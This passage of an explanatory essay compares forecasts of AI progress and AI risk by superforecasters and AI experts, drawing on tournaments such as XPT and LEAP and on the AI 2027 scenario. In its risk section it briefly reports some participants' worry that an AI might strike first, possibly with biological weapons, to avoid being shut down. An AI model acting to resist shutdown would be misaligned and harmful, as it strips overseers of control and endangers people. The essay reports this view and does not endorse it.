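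The project's lead could therefore have come from better forecasters, a better way of combining forecasts, or both. The project also tried other ways of combining its volunteers' forecasts, which helps separate these explanations. Leech and Yagudin report the results in their review and in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

| How the project combined volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
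|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

When both groups used a market, most of the lead disappeared. Nobody has published results from applying the algorithm to the analysts' own forecasts, but it would probably have improved them too. The study also didn't test superforecasters separately, because the algorithm used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well.

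Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, concede that nobody has directly comparable data on superforecasters and the analysts' market. They add that superforecasters trading in their own market a year later were about as accurate as the algorithm. If the algorithm easily beat the analysts' market one year and superforecasters matched the algorithm the next, superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it combines results from different years and questions, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.

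It is also unclear how many of the analysts were specialists on the questions they answered. They could choose their questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have bet on the price of the rouble. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that most intelligence forecasts appear in written reports by subject specialists. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 such reports with the market's. The reports gave no numbers, so other analysts had to read them and turn the wording into probabilities. The comparison depended heavily on who these readers were. Their average scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who forecast well themselves produced the better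 scores.

A fairer test covered 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. IFP notes that these experts had chosen to forecast, so the gap might be larger for experts in general. If AI is similar, AI researchers who forecast regularly and track their accuracy deserve the most weight.

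Those who prefer generalist forecasters can reply that even if the best AI researchers predict better than anyone else, a policymaker may not know who they are, because most researchers have no public forecasting record. Superforecasters do have one, so the policymaker may be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert.

### Inside information and reasons to exaggerate

Researchers at AI companies can use models months before the public sees them. They also know about experiments that outsiders never hear of, including failures. Inside information like this can be very valuable in forecasting. IFP reports that US intelligence was warning from early December 2021 of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, while forecasters on Metaculus did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022.

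Secret information doesn't always improve predictions, however. Analysts with classified information did no better than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers when both groups used prediction markets. Experiments have also found that people give information more weight when they think it is secret, which psychologists call the secrecy heuristic. An unreleased model is good evidence about what the public will be able to use next year, but much weaker evidence about whether progress will slow down in the 2030s.

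AI companies also have reasons to predict rapid progress, because such predictions can attract investors and staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. The leaders may know something the experts don't, or they may be promoting their products. Even sincere employees are not a neutral sample, because optimists are more likely to join.

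These incentives make a prediction weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has strong private evidence of rapid progress, and its chief executive then predicts rapid progress. If the executive would make that prediction 90% of the time with such evidence and 60% of the time without it, the outsider should raise that estimate only to 27%. An engineer answering an anonymous survey might make the same prediction 80% of the time with the evidence and 20% of the time without it, which would justify raising the estimate from 20% to 50%.

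### What Tetlock's findings never tested

Some people add a few years to any date an AI researcher gives, to correct for the researcher's enthusiasm, and call this taking the "outside view". People trust the phrase because Tetlock's books recommend taking the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argues that people now use the phrase for many kinds of reasoning that Tetlock never tested.

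"Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which starts from the base rate for similar cases. Kokotajlo has heard people use the term for extending trends, deferring to surveys, and dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He accepts that each of these can be useful but thinks each needs its own defence. For example, someone who adds years to a forecast to correct for enthusiasm is relying on intuition to decide how many, and is ignoring any bias in the other direction.

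Kokotajlo also objects to the argument that people must use the outside view for advanced AI because it has no precedent. He thinks the lack of precedent is a reason against using it, since reference classes work best when there are many close precedents. He is right that Tetlock's results don't support every argument called an "outside view." But his objection doesn't show that AI researchers' own models of progress are reliable, and he still recommends using reference classes where good ones exist.

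His critics reply that forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had to choose among many possible reference classes, and still did well. They think people are more often misled by their own detailed theories. One such theory held that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. But Hans Moravec had already suggested in *Mind Children* that AI had recently reached insect level, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had done so in the 1970s. Anyone who knew this history had reason to doubt the newer claim without knowing how the newer systems worked.

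## What happened when experts and superforecasters answered the same AI questions

Since 2021, researchers have put the same AI questions to good general forecasters and to people who work on AI. These comparisons help to show which group predicts AI progress better, something neither EPJ nor the IARPA tournament could show. It is harder to say whether the results also show whom to believe about AI's long-term dangers.

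In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores rose much faster than the superforecasters expected, and forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 again underestimated progress. Accounts differ on how experts compared. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress most and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts were even further off than the forecasters.

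### How the XPT worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Tetlock helped to design, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these numbers, but her table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so there must have been more than 80.

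Two analysts separately reviewed each applicant's publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert and on which topics, and a third settled disagreements. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, but they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

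Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team to debate and revise again. In the last stage, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the four stages, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts.

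The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2030. They could not do this for later questions, such as those about 2100, so they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

### Who came closer on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subject were almost equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

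As in EPJ's other main result, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that continued the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suit simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat "no change" but not trend extrapolation.

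On AI, however, the two groups differed. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
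| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. How much this should increase trust in the experts depends on how the four results are related.

The actual MATH score was 2.3 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started with no preference between the two groups would then be over 98% sure that the experts had the better picture of AI progress.

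But the four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this pushed up all of them. Anyone who had expected fast progress in general would have done well on every row of the table. If the four outcomes always occurred together or not at all, they would count as one result, with a typical ratio of about 2.8 to 1, and the same reader would be only 74% sure. The right figure is somewhere between 74% and 98%, probably much nearer to 74%.

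The tournament's climate questions also weaken the case for the experts, because some of their lead on AI may come from a general optimism about technology. In both fields they expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

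### What LEAP has added since 2025

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed a much larger group every month since June 2025. When the panel launched, the Forecasting Research Institute listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. LEAP counts the economists and policy workers as experts, so some of its experts may never have trained an AI model.

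The type of expertise made little difference to the forecasts. In the first three rounds, the institute compared each type of expert with every other type on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If technical knowledge gave people a distinctive view of AI's future, computer scientists should have differed more from economists. The result resembles EPJ's finding about specialists and educated outsiders, but it doesn't show how accurate the groups were.

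Superforecasters agreed with the experts on most questions. Where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less AI progress. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

Some early answers are now in. The table combines LEAP's own figures with Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts and events.

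| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 23% of experts expected AI to have nearly mastered it by the end of 2030 | AI scored 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
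| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and jobs by now | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The evaluation group METR measures the task lengths in the second row by how long a skilled person would need. When LEAP began asking that question on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the record almost to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. On this question, superforecasters predicted progress at least as fast as experts did.

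Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Some leaders were further off than that. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025.

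Todd also identifies a mistake that could have led many people to underestimate progress. Scores on these tests tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and then expects the score to go from 10% to 12% will guess far too low. Forecasters can avoid this error if they have some familiarity with how test scores behave, even if they haven't made a career in AI.

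Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and what customers would pay for it, but most of them were right that the wider economy would not yet change much, as the last row of the table shows. AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting economic change, because it depends on how employers behave.

### Superforecasters change their minds

By spring 2026, the earlier contrast between worried experts who expected fast progress and sceptical superforecasters no longer fully held. LEAP asked its panelists for the year in which most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 2047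 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Three years is small compared with the range of the experts' forecasts. They put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on 2065 or later. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%.

Superforecasters had also changed their forecasts more than experts had over the previous nine months. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, their average expectation for AI in 2040 rose by 0.39 levels, while the experts' rose by 0.20. They now expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. Tetlock's foxes responded to failed predictions in the same way. Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of slow AI progress are therefore a poor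 guide to what they think now.

Another widely quoted LEAP result was partly a reporting mistake. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance that it would happen. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think there is almost no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. Critics also complained that even the "slow" description had AI handling about half of day-long freelance programming jobs, which left no separate option for people who expected less.

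### AI 2027 and the danger of picking winners afterwards

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other specialist forecasters published in April 2025, came closer to what happened than most of the panel's forecasts did. It described, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. It has mostly erred by overestimating the pace of progress, while everyone else mostly underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, progress that takes 18 months in the scenario would take two years.

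The average combines overestimates and underestimates. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For the length of coding tasks, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 66% as fast as on the graph the team first published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a central run of the model behind that graph.

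Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, though they published every prediction and result for others to check. A bigger problem is that people now single out *AI 2027* from many published AI forecasts because it did well. If 20 forecasters each had a one-in-ten chance of coming this close by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. The Good Judgment Project dealt with this problem by choosing its superforecasters after one year and scoring them on the next year's questions. A similar test for *AI 2027* is still under way, and nobody can yet score its boldest claims, which are about AI taking over AI research and what follows.

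Readers can now also consult AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several of these systems roughly match superforecasters on general questions, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this.

### Whether any of this settles who is right about risk

In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The experts predicted AI test scores more accurately, but that doesn't establish that their extinction estimate is also more accurate.

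The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. But only a few of those questions concerned AI, so there could easily be a link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk that the data don't show.

The two groups disagree about more than the speed of progress, which is a better reason to doubt that accuracy on MATH scores shows who is right about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and was still six times as high under the shared assumption. Much of the remaining disagreement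 was about what would happen after AGI arrived. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise and that people would fight back. Worried participants thought an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, perhaps with biological weapons.

Four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Some participants blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames.

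A follow-up study makes the format a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but the two groups still barely converged.

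The groups also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might settle their disagreement. They began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to the most useful question to narrow that gap by about one point. Yet both gave close to a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might cause a disaster. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or some other disaster on a vast scale, and the worried group gave 40%.

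Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict each other's answers, seems to favour the superforecasters. They scored higher than the experts, and people who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters owed their lead to predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Knowing what colleagues think helps people win prizes for reciprocal scoring, but nobody has shown that it predicts accuracy about events 80 years away.

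Even if humanity survives to 2100, that would not settle the argument, because the experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030, and some separate the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1. Other questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who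 don't.
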